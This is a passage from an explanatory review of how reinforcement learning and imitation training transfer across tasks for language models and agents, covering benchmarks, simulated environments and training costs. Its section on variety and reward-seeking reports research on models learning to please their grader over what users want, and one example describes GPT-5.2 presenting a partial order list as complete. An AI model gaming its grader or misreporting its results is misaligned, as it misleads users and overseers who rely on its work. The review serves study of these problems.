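The result was less discouraging when the researchers trained a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, on maths. Its score outside maths rose by 1.41 points. Its medical score rose from 20.1 to 53.5 percent, although maths problems can hardly have taught it medicine. As with the Python test, the model probably learned to present answers properly. This transfer is real and useful, but a developer could get it more cheaply.

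### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

The conclusions of two other studies from 2025 sound much more favourable to reinforcement learning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game in which a model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, a king counts as 10, so a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 make 24 by addition. In testing, the king counts as 13, so adding the cards gives 27, but $13 \times 2 - 8 \div 4$ makes 24. The instructions state the rule each time, so a model that has learned to follow them should adapt.

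They used the same design for street navigation, training on compass directions and testing on turns such as "left" and "slightly right". Both training methods started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Test with changed rules | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, problems solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

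Versions with pictures gave the same pattern. The imitating model's performance in navigation collapsed so completely that it probably kept answering "north" when the rules no longer allowed it. Reinforcement learning avoided this, though its gain in the card game was only 3.5 points. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed some imitation first, to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

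Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer between subjects by training two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems alone. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other with GRPO, using only the final answers.

| Average score | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
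|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and other tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores it summarises average 51.0. The two methods were fairly close in maths and far apart on tasks that need little reasoning. On an instruction-following test, for example, the imitating copy's score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 percent, while the reinforcement learning copy's stayed at about 70.

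Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text the model already writes, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's text. The imitating copy's word choices did change more, but on tasks needing little reasoning, one measure of change inside the network was almost the same for the two copies (38.2 against 36.9). The size of the internal change therefore doesn't explain a 32-point difference in scores.

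These findings are compatible with those of *Breaking Barriers*, which compared models with their own earlier versions, because a method can beat imitation and still bring little benefit outside the subject it was used to teach. The studies also started from different models. Huan and colleagues began with one that had only learned to predict text, so it had a lot to gain from learning to work through a problem and give a clear answer. The model in Hu and colleagues' controlled study already did this, so their experiment measured what further practice added. Chu and colleagues tested changed rules within one task, which is a much smaller change than going from algebra to law.

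Later work weakens the claim that imitation only memorises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that scores in subjects outside the training data can fall early in imitation training and then recover, so a study that stops training too soon will record a failure. Training on long worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised scores in several subjects. Stronger models learned reusable procedures, while weaker ones mostly copied the length of the solutions.

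Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of causes and effects. Reinforcement learning generalised better than imitation only for some combinations of model size and training difficulty, and only when the model was already reasonably competent. GRPO can learn from a group of attempts only if at least one succeeds, which would produce such a competence threshold.

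### What benchmark scores can hide

Most claims about reasoning models rest on benchmarks with separate training and test questions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that separation matters by training one model on the training questions and another on the test questions. The second model should have a large advantage because it has already seen the questions it is tested on.

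With reinforcement learning, training on the test questions gave almost no advantage over training on the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.80 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, before reinforcement learning, 74.04 after it on the training questions, and 74.00 after it on the test questions. On a medical exam, the scores after training were 75.20 and 75.60, respectively. Imitation produced the expected gap on MATH, where a model that imitated worked solutions from the training set scored 42.00 and one trained on the test questions scored 64.20.

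Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test questions are too alike for such benchmarks to measure generalisation. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning is bad at memorising, because a mark of 0 or 1 carries very little information about the correct answer. Both may be true, and either way a high test score is weak evidence of how well a model will do on other kinds of problems.

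Their further tests give some support to the first reading. They trained a model on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested it on sets that were less and less similar. Its advantage over the untrained model shrank from 7.25 points on the nearest set to 1.25 on the fourth, and on the farthest it did 2.5 points worse. The steady decline is better evidence than the 2.5-point loss, which is a difference of only two problems because each set had 80.

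In another test, the researchers changed a rule of mathematics, for instance by putting addition before multiplication, and told the model to use it. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent. In one example, the model used the ordinary order instead. But they compared only models that had already had reinforcement learning, so the habit may well come from earlier training on text.

Familiarity with a type of test can also distort comparisons between models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment in which apparent gaps between newer and older models disappeared when researchers trained every model on a benchmark's format before testing.

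### Whether the training adds abilities

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it now reliably solves ones it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

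Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves A in 10 percent of attempts and B in 2 percent. Afterwards, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 55% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to anyone who asks once. But given enough attempts, the original model can solve more problems.

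*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more problems on one science and maths benchmark before training than after it.

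Lucky guesses could explain this, so the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-maths problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but can reduce the range of problems they can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend that range.

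Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known reply in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, so that no model could have been trained on the problems before. For example, if $f$ reverses a word and $g$ writes it twice, then $f(\text{cat})$ is "tac", $g(\text{cat})$ is "catcat", and $g(f(\text{cat}))$ is "tactac". A model first learned the single functions by imitation. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught it to handle unseen combinations, including ones with more than two. This ability also carried over to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills. Imitation on the same data produced neither the ability to handle unseen combinations nor the transfer to a different task.

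Yuan and colleagues had to train on combinations of functions to get this result. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but no better at combining them. They also argue that the pass@k result holds only for tasks where the original model already does well given many attempts, which leaves little new for training to add.

Other experiments also suggest that models need to practise skills in combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practised two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems that required both, and accuracy stayed near zero where a problem needed a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary maths problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on chains of two problems raised its accuracy on chains of three to 69 percent, compared with 40 percent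 after training on the separate problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, and recommends it for agents that must pass the result of one tool to another.

It is less certain whether a model can learn to combine skills from reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had imitated some two-part problems learned to solve three- to five-part ones. A model that knew the same skills but had seen no examples of combining them did not improve at all. The paper notes that this seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result. Their model started out with far more general training, which may have supplied the examples that the other model lacked.

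How well a model combines skills also depends on the structure of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The skills it learned through reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers and to new arrangements of the calculation. But the model learned calculations that split evenly into two halves earlier than long, lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable on some lopsided forms.

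Abdulsalam and colleagues created all of their small model's original training data themselves to rule out hidden examples. The model first learned to rewrite strings one rule at a time. In one puzzle language, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" takes two steps to become "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within a length limit too short for applying one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the model before reinforcement learning solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, but afterward it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to go from "bae" to "a" directly, and it reused this kind of shortcut across problems.

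The experiment was repeated with a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logical circuits. The model learned shortcuts that still worked with new variable names. It also learned one that training had never required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. These shortcuts are abstractions in the sense that they are reusable procedures, and a reward for the final answer was enough to produce them. However, the problems were hard because of the length limit. The original model knew every step and might have solved many of the problems with more space. The experiment therefore shows a model becoming more efficient, and is weaker evidence about whether it can find ideas that it can't build from steps it already knows.

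The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical pass@k test to detect. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model completes the proof 12 percent of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now prove something it almost never could before.

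### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

AI systems have since solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?*, published by Live Science that month. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample, found by an internal model, that settles the invariant subspace problem.

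These proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems only retrieve solutions they could already produce in a few hundred attempts. They don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, though, because nobody has compared the same systems with and without it. Running ten thousand agents for days also resembles a pass@k test with a very large $k$, in which a proof checker picks out the success. The source of the idea for Navier–Stokes is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

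The proofs show great depth in a subject where every step can be checked, so this kind of training should work best there. Alone, they do not measure breadth, which would require comparing the model's performance on other tasks with that of a copy trained without the mathematics. Other abilities have clearly not kept pace. GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same autumn, averaged less than half marks on XDOF's robot tasks.

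### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, see results in mathematics as the beginning of something more general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems have used up much of the best human data and that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

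Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in the same way from the rest of the world, over months or years, with rewards based on what happens. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. They object to ordinary human feedback because people usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a rater who underestimates a good idea will teach the system to avoid it. People can also give feedback based on results, for example by reporting whether a cake recipe worked after eating the cake.

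Training on checkable problems shows where new knowledge can come from, but it does less to solve the problem of transfer. A proof checker responds in seconds and is almost never wrong, while an exam result used as a reward for teaching arrives months later and depends on much besides the teaching. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that a single mark after a long attempt carries very little information, and this applies even more strongly to rewards like exam results.

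Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considers the central weakness of current AI. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career from a second student who does nearly as well after 100 hours of practice. Sutskever suspects that developers make the problem worse by designing training environments to resemble the benchmarks they want their models to do well on.

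The results from *Breaking Barriers* and from Chen and colleagues' similarity test fit this description well, at least for small models. None of these studies gave people the same practice, so they don't show how much worse the models are than people. The mathematical results also came after the interview, and settling a problem like Navier–Stokes would be valuable even if the skill didn't transfer to other work. But if Sutskever is right about transfer, Silver and Sutton's programme would require a great deal of training, because an agent would need its own long experience of each kind of work.

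## Language agents trained in simulated environments

A language agent reads text, such as a web page or a program's output, writes a command, reads the reply, and repeats this until it finishes the task. Developers train agents much as they train reasoning models, often with GRPO, but they score the agent at the end of a whole rollout in a simulated shop, house or office. Transfer matters a great deal because developers cannot simulate every program and workplace where people will want to use an agent.

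### Training in one environment and testing in others

Two studies, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Xi and colleagues, trained agents in one text-based environment at a time and tested them in several. Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four environments: household chores, web shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated science laboratory. Training on chores raised the model's success rate at chores from 25.8 to 73.0 percent, but its success rate at shopping fell from 34.4 to 15.2 percent. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on household chores, its score on chores rose from 26.6 to 92.0, and its average score in four other environments rose by 3.1 points.

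Both studies used the simulated household and the simulated shop, so their results in these two environments can be compared. Liu and colleagues started their experiments from two different models.

| Training → test | Liu and colleagues, first starting model | Liu and colleagues, second starting model | Xi and colleagues, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household → shopping | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 | 28.6 → 34.3 |
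| Shopping → household | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 | 26.6 → 24.1 |

In both studies, most of what an agent learned did not transfer to other environments. Across all pairs of environments, 16 of the 18 out-of-domain scores in the first study fell. In the second study, 15 of the 20 out-of-domain scores for the 7-billion-parameter model rose, but the average rise was only 3.4 points, compared with 41.5 points in the environment where the agent trained.

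Differences in the models' starting skills probably explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' first starting model had only recently and partly learned to shop, so household training damaged that skill. Their second had imitated transcripts of shopping, household and laboratory tasks, and it lost far less of that skill.

The Qwen models had no such preparation but already scored some points in every environment. Training such a model in a first environment can teach it habits that help in most others, such as writing valid commands and reacting to replies. The Llama models had learned some of these habits before measurement began, so further training had less to teach them and could damage more of what they had learned. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

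The results also depend on the choice of tests. Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agents gained an average of 10.6 points in a grid world they had not trained in, but only about 1.7 points across the pairs that used other tests. The grid world and the shop gave partial credit, so a score could rise without the agent finishing more tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes.

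Transfer was much stronger within a single environment. Xi and colleagues sorted tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks. On hard household tasks, the same approach raised the score from 21.4 to 89.7. The untrained agent had apparently struggled mainly with operating the simulated shop or house, which it could learn just as well from easy tasks. Hard search questions improved only from 10.4 to 21.1, perhaps because an agent can know how to use a search engine without knowing what to search for.

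### What keeps a skill from transferring

An agent can fail in a new environment just because the controls work differently. This probably happened to the agents that relied on the grid world's list of actions. Grid-world training lowered scores in the shop even when it followed other training. An agent trained on a crafting game scored 38.3 in the shop, but 23.0 after further training in the grid world.

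Uninformative replies make it harder for agents to adapt. The household simulator answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens," whether the agent has misnamed an object or used an unsupported verb, so the reply doesn't show what to correct. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on shopping and the one trained on search questions both did worse at household chores than the untrained model.

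Missing background knowledge is another likely cause. The crafting game and the grid world require little knowledge of the outside world, and every 7-billion-parameter agent trained in other environments improved in both. Answering questions with a search engine requires more of it, and training in other environments raised scores on that task by at most 2.1 points.

Agents also lose track of information when an environment gives them more text than they are used to. Xi and colleagues had a language model sort failed attempts by type. In the simulated shop, inconsistent memory accounted for 4.3 percent of failures by agents trained in that environment and 21.9 percent of failures by agents trained in other environments.

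Liu and colleagues instead looked for the cause in the training environment. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved other skills better than training on realistic housework. Before training, the second starting model succeeded on 38.3 percent of shop tasks and 18.0 percent of laboratory tasks. Puzzle training lowered these rates to 34.0 and 13.0 percent, while household training lowered them to 30.5 and 10.0 percent. The laboratory result is surprising because those tasks involve handling objects in much the same way as the household tasks. With the first starting model, the two kinds of training were practically tied on shopping.

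The researchers propose that training in a simulated environment preserves an agent's other skills better when the environment gives it more to read and requires longer plans. An agent that reads only short, tidy descriptions gets little practice at picking out relevant details. A typical Sokoban state takes 3,114 characters to describe, and a household state takes 1,572.

The evidence on planning is weaker. It rests on the average length of an attempt, with every failure counted as 50 steps, which was 44.0 steps for Sokoban and 42.0 for housework. Because most attempts failed, this average mainly reflects the failure rate. If the model succeeded as often in these runs as in the main tests, its successful attempts took about seven steps in Sokoban and 13 in housework, so housework may have required longer plans.

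Sokoban's advantage also depended on when training stopped. After twice as many training steps, the Sokoban-trained agent still had a 36.9 percent success rate in the shop but only 9.7 percent in the laboratory, about the same as the household agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, with just four environments, the pattern is only a useful lead.

Structural similarity between tasks may predict transfer better than realism does. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on six kinds of negotiation and coordination games, including haggling over prices, dividing up items and arranging meetings. Training on one game improved performance on games with similar structures, and training on one broad game with several issues to settle helped with nearly all the others. Training on games whose structure resembled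 none of the others did not transfer. The large gain in shopping after training with a search engine also fits this pattern, since both tasks reward short, well-chosen queries.

### Remedies for lost skills

Liu and colleagues tried a text version of domain randomisation, adding irrelevant remarks about wall colours to training. Out-of-domain success was higher with the extra text in 11 of 15 comparisons and lower in three, with an average improvement of 2.8 points. In the best case, an agent trained on shopping reached 25.8 percent success at chores, compared with 17.0 percent without the remarks. It was the only agent trained with the extra text that ended above its starting score, which was 21.9 percent. For the others, the remarks at most reduced the loss in out-of-domain success. Adding too much text made the original task hard to learn.

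Having the agent write out its reasoning before each command made a larger difference in some cases. The table compares household agents that did this with agents that wrote only commands.

| Household agent | First starting model, chores | First starting model, shopping | Second starting model, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 73.0% | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Commands only | 77.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

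The agent that wrote only commands did slightly better at chores but almost completely lost the ability to shop. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned reactions tailored to the house, and that written reasoning made such shortcuts less likely. But the agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, which may explain some of the loss. Reasoning didn't always help. Shopping agents trained from the first starting model solved 17.8 percent of Sokoban puzzles without reasoning and 12.8 percent with it.

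Hua and colleagues found that reasoning also helped in negotiation. They trained some models to imitate only actions, and others to imitate actions together with reasoning about what the other party wanted and would do next. The models that learned the reasoning did better in every environment and generalised better across them.

Imitation training before reinforcement learning helps a model keep the skills it covers, which is why the second starting model lost less shopping ability. It may also make other skills easier to lose. The imitation data contained no Sokoban, and household training then lowered the second model's Sokoban success from 14.1 to 9.8 percent, while the first model's rose slightly. These changes are small, but they suggest that imitation training should cover as many kinds of task as possible.

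The most direct remedy is to train in several environments. Xi and colleagues trained a model in all five of their environments, either one after another or in a random mixture, and both approaches worked about equally well. The model mostly kept its earlier skills, although it forgot more about doing chores and answering search questions than about the other tasks. Training this way produces a more capable agent, but the experiment can't show better transfer because every test environment was also a training environment.

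The order of training environments did affect transfer to environments not used in training. An agent trained first in the grid world and then on search questions beat one trained in the reverse order by 15.6 points in the crafting game and 10.0 points at chores. Xi and colleagues think it helps to start with an environment that gives plenty of feedback. Within a single environment, starting with easier tasks sometimes helped too. Training on easy crafting tasks and then hard ones gave a score of 64.0 on the hard tasks, compared with 52.3 for training on a mixture of the two.

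### Larger models and richer training

Other experiments, with larger models or many more environments, have produced better transfer. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, turned programming problems into about 13,000 small environments. One problem is to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. The agent solves it with tools that report the list's length and the target, look up a single position, and submit an answer, rather than by writing a program that reads the list. If the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8, the agent might look up the third, first and second numbers and then submit 9.

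A language model wrote the environments, so many contained errors. To find the usable ones, the researchers had a model write ten solutions for each environment and kept the environment only if at least one solution passed every test. They also removed tasks that were too easy or needed too few tool calls. Without this second filter, the average score on outside tests rose by 3.9 points instead of 7.3.

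In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) took nearly the opposite approach and built one detailed environment. They work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. The environment simulates customer support at an online shop for computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders, products and policies. In one task, an agent must find all of November's orders for a product, but the search tool returns at most ten results at a time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

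Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. Another language model checked each answer against a rubric written by experts. On new tasks from the same environment, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 25.37 to 36.76 percent. The table shows some results from tests that were not part of each study's training.

| Training | Outside test | Before | After |
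|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym, 32-billion-parameter model | Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 41.4 | 54.4 |
| CodeGym, 32-billion-parameter model | Household chores | 66.8 | 80.8 |
| CodeGym, 32-billion-parameter model | Logic puzzles | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| CoreCraft | Retail customer service (τ²-bench) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| CoreCraft | Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| CoreCraft | Several function calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |

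The Toolathlon result is CoreCraft's most impressive, because the tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The trained model also became more reliable, solving 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from ten.

Mehta and colleagues attribute their results to the quality, diversity and realism of their environment, but they did not train on a simpler version for comparison. CodeGym's number lists don't resemble a shop, yet training on them raised retail customer-service scores by 13 points. We can't use these figures to rank the two approaches, because the base models and the versions of the test differ. But they show that training in an environment can improve customer-service scores even when the environment doesn't resemble customer service, which is consistent with the Sokoban result.

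Du and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. Training the 32-billion-parameter model to copy ideal solutions raised its score on new CodeGym tasks from 30.1 to 65.6 but lowered its average on outside tests from 42.3 to 41.3. Training it to copy a stronger model's successful attempts raised the outside average to 47.9, close to the 49.6 from reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing realistic attempts, with their reasoning and adjustments, rather than from trial and error.

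### Language models as simulators

Someone has to program a conventional environment. A learned text simulator replaces that program with a language model that reads the agent's command and predicts the reply. For example, if the agent asks a simulated computer to install a package, the simulator writes the progress messages and perhaps a disk-full error. Such a simulator can stand in for software that is hard to copy, but its replies can be wrong.

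*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes simulators trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains, including command lines, phones and web search. To test transfer, the team took a model without this training and trained it to predict only command-line replies. A language model scored the predictions out of 100 against the real replies.

| Domain | Before | After command-line training |
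|---|---|---|
| Command line | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Calls to other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the gains in the other domains appeared within ten training steps, so some may come from learning the format and level of detail that the judge scored highly. And the scores measure how well the model predicts replies, not how well it chooses actions.

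A separate experiment tested whether training a model only to predict replies also makes it better at acting. A 35-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 33.3 to 39.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Its score on a function-calling benchmark, a kind of task not included in the prediction training, rose from 62.3 to 71.3. In one task, both versions encountered an email server that rejected unknown recipients. The trained version correctly predicted that changing the mail routing wouldn't help, because the server checks recipients first, and it changed the right setting. The untrained version predicted that changing the routing would help, and it ran out of time.

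These gains are more encouraging than the results of the orbit experiments, where a model predicted accurately but didn't learn a law it could apply elsewhere. One reason may be that an agent can use a predicted reply directly when choosing a command, whereas the orbit model had to convert predicted positions into forces. But the team compared the trained model only with the same model before this training, so the same amount of reinforcement learning on another task might also have helped.

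Training agents inside the simulator gave mixed results. In simulations of office-type work on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, it raised scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. Training with a general Qwen model as the simulator gave almost no improvement. For agents that use many software tools, training with the specially trained simulator lowered the Toolathlon score from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose, to 36.1, only when the team gave the simulator detailed notes about each environment's hidden state and instructions to cause particular difficulties, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results.

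For web search, the team had the simulator generate fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. The simulator also left full answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open pages. After this practice, the agent scored 50.3 on a test with real web searches, up from 34.0. An agent trained for the same time with a live search engine reached 45.6. Real search results often contained enough information to answer a training question, so this agent learned to open fewer pages, which was a less useful habit for the test.

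### How much depends on prior knowledge

A model may need some competence at a task before training on one version of it transfers to another. *Playing with Fire* tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The study used several scaffolds, the prompts and software that control how much of the game's state the model sees and how much it must work out. A 4-billion-parameter model improved greatly with the scaffolds it trained on but failed with a new one that required basic knowledge of the game. A 120-billion-parameter model, which played better even before this training, transferred its gains to every new scaffold.

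The two models also differ in size, so prior knowledge of Hanabi may not be the whole explanation. Other studies support a weaker claim, that a model seems to need enough skill to succeed sometimes and detect its mistakes, but more skill beyond that point doesn't guarantee more transfer. The smallest CodeGym model often repeated a failed tool call with the same inputs. CodeGym training raised the average outside score by 2.8 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7.3 points for one with 32 billion, but only 4.1 points for one with 72 billion. Xi and colleagues' two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, gained almost the same amount on average in new environments.

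Training can also make a weak model easier to train further, which an immediate transfer test doesn't measure. In the Hanabi study, the small model trained on 10,000 exercises in working out what each player could know. This skill did not carry over directly to new scaffolds, but when the model then trained on the full game, it reached the original model's reward level in about half as many steps. On hard logic problems unrelated to Hanabi, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 15 to 37 percent, and then to 61 percent after further Hanabi training.

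### The bet on many environments

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) suggests that if training in one environment transfers a little, training in thousands might produce an agent that can handle nearly anything. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 had learned from such a wide range of text that it could attempt new tasks from a few examples. The paper predicts that reinforcement learning will change in the same way once developers train on enough varied environments.

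They base their estimate of how much practice this would take on DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person nearly six years of non-stop work. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ calculations, roughly a thousandth of what they expect a future training run to use. Scaling up in proportion gives about 6,000 years of human work, so they put the total on the order of 10,000 years.

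To get that many tasks, they propose having models reproduce existing software. The model receives a detailed specification, and a program checks whether its version behaves exactly like the original. They acknowledge that good tests take a lot of engineering and that exact copying is an unusual kind of programming, and they doubt that it would teach management or planning outside software. The three wrote for Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces with the aim of automating the whole economy, so they have a stake in the idea. Large laboratories are also interested in environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

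The experiments so far partly support the idea that training in many simulated environments helps agents with other tasks. CodeGym shows that training in thousands of simple environments can improve performance on rather different tasks, though it didn't test whether hundreds would work as well. In game worlds, more variety mostly improved performance in similar worlds. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can now generate environments in bulk, so the bottleneck is what each one contains. They say an environment needs enough depth of behaviour and should target the interactions that an agent gets wrong. Qwen-AgentWorld's failures without detailed notes also suggest that an environment's content matters.

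The Remote Labor Index is a tougher test because it uses real paid freelance projects. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, but scores have since risen sharply.

Such a fast rise is hard to explain if agents learn only tricks that work in their training environments. Barnett and colleagues would have hoped for this result, although the best agent still falls short on most projects. But the newer models also differ in their general training, size and surrounding software, and some of their training environments may closely resemble freelance work. A fair test of the bet would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total computing, and compare the copies' scores on the index.

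### Variety and reward-seeking

Varied training could also encourage reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, even when the user wants something else. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes this strategy more likely to emerge. In the paper's toy mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough.

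Suppose that a model has a separate habit for each environment, such as always sorting a shop's listings by price, and that each habit starts with a weight of 1,000, while reward-seeking starts with a weight of 1. Training makes 1,000 updates, each of which multiplies the weight of any strategy that would have worked in that environment by 1.01. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so every update increases its weight, while a habit gains weight only from updates in its own environment.

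| Number of environments | Updates for each special habit | Final weight of each special habit | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 21,000,000 | about 21,000 |
| 10 | 100 | about 2,700 | about 21,000 |
| 100 | 10 | about 1,100 | about 21,000 |

The same calculation favours every strategy that works everywhere, including reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, which are the general skills that Barnett and colleagues want varied training to teach. If every grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a careful agent and a reward-seeking one earn the same training scores, just as "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same scores on the original CoinRun levels. If some graders have flaws, the reward-seeking agent earns more by exploiting them.

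Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during real training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This links reward-seeking to more reinforcement learning, but a single run doesn't test whether a wider variety of environments would have made it worse.

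## What human feedback and simulated experience cost

When a skill transfers, the developer doesn't have to pay to teach it again. Teaching a skill has four main costs: people's time, the training environments, the computing power used for practice, and checking that everything works. Vendors often sell several of these together, so adding up published prices would count some work twice.

### People's time

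Developers usually buy human comparisons by contract. Lambert's textbook gives the example of a smaller contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks settling the instructions, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones. Lambert gives no price for a single comparison, but if such a contract supplied 50,000, each would cost $10. If the buyer kept only 40,000 of them, each one kept would cost $12.50.

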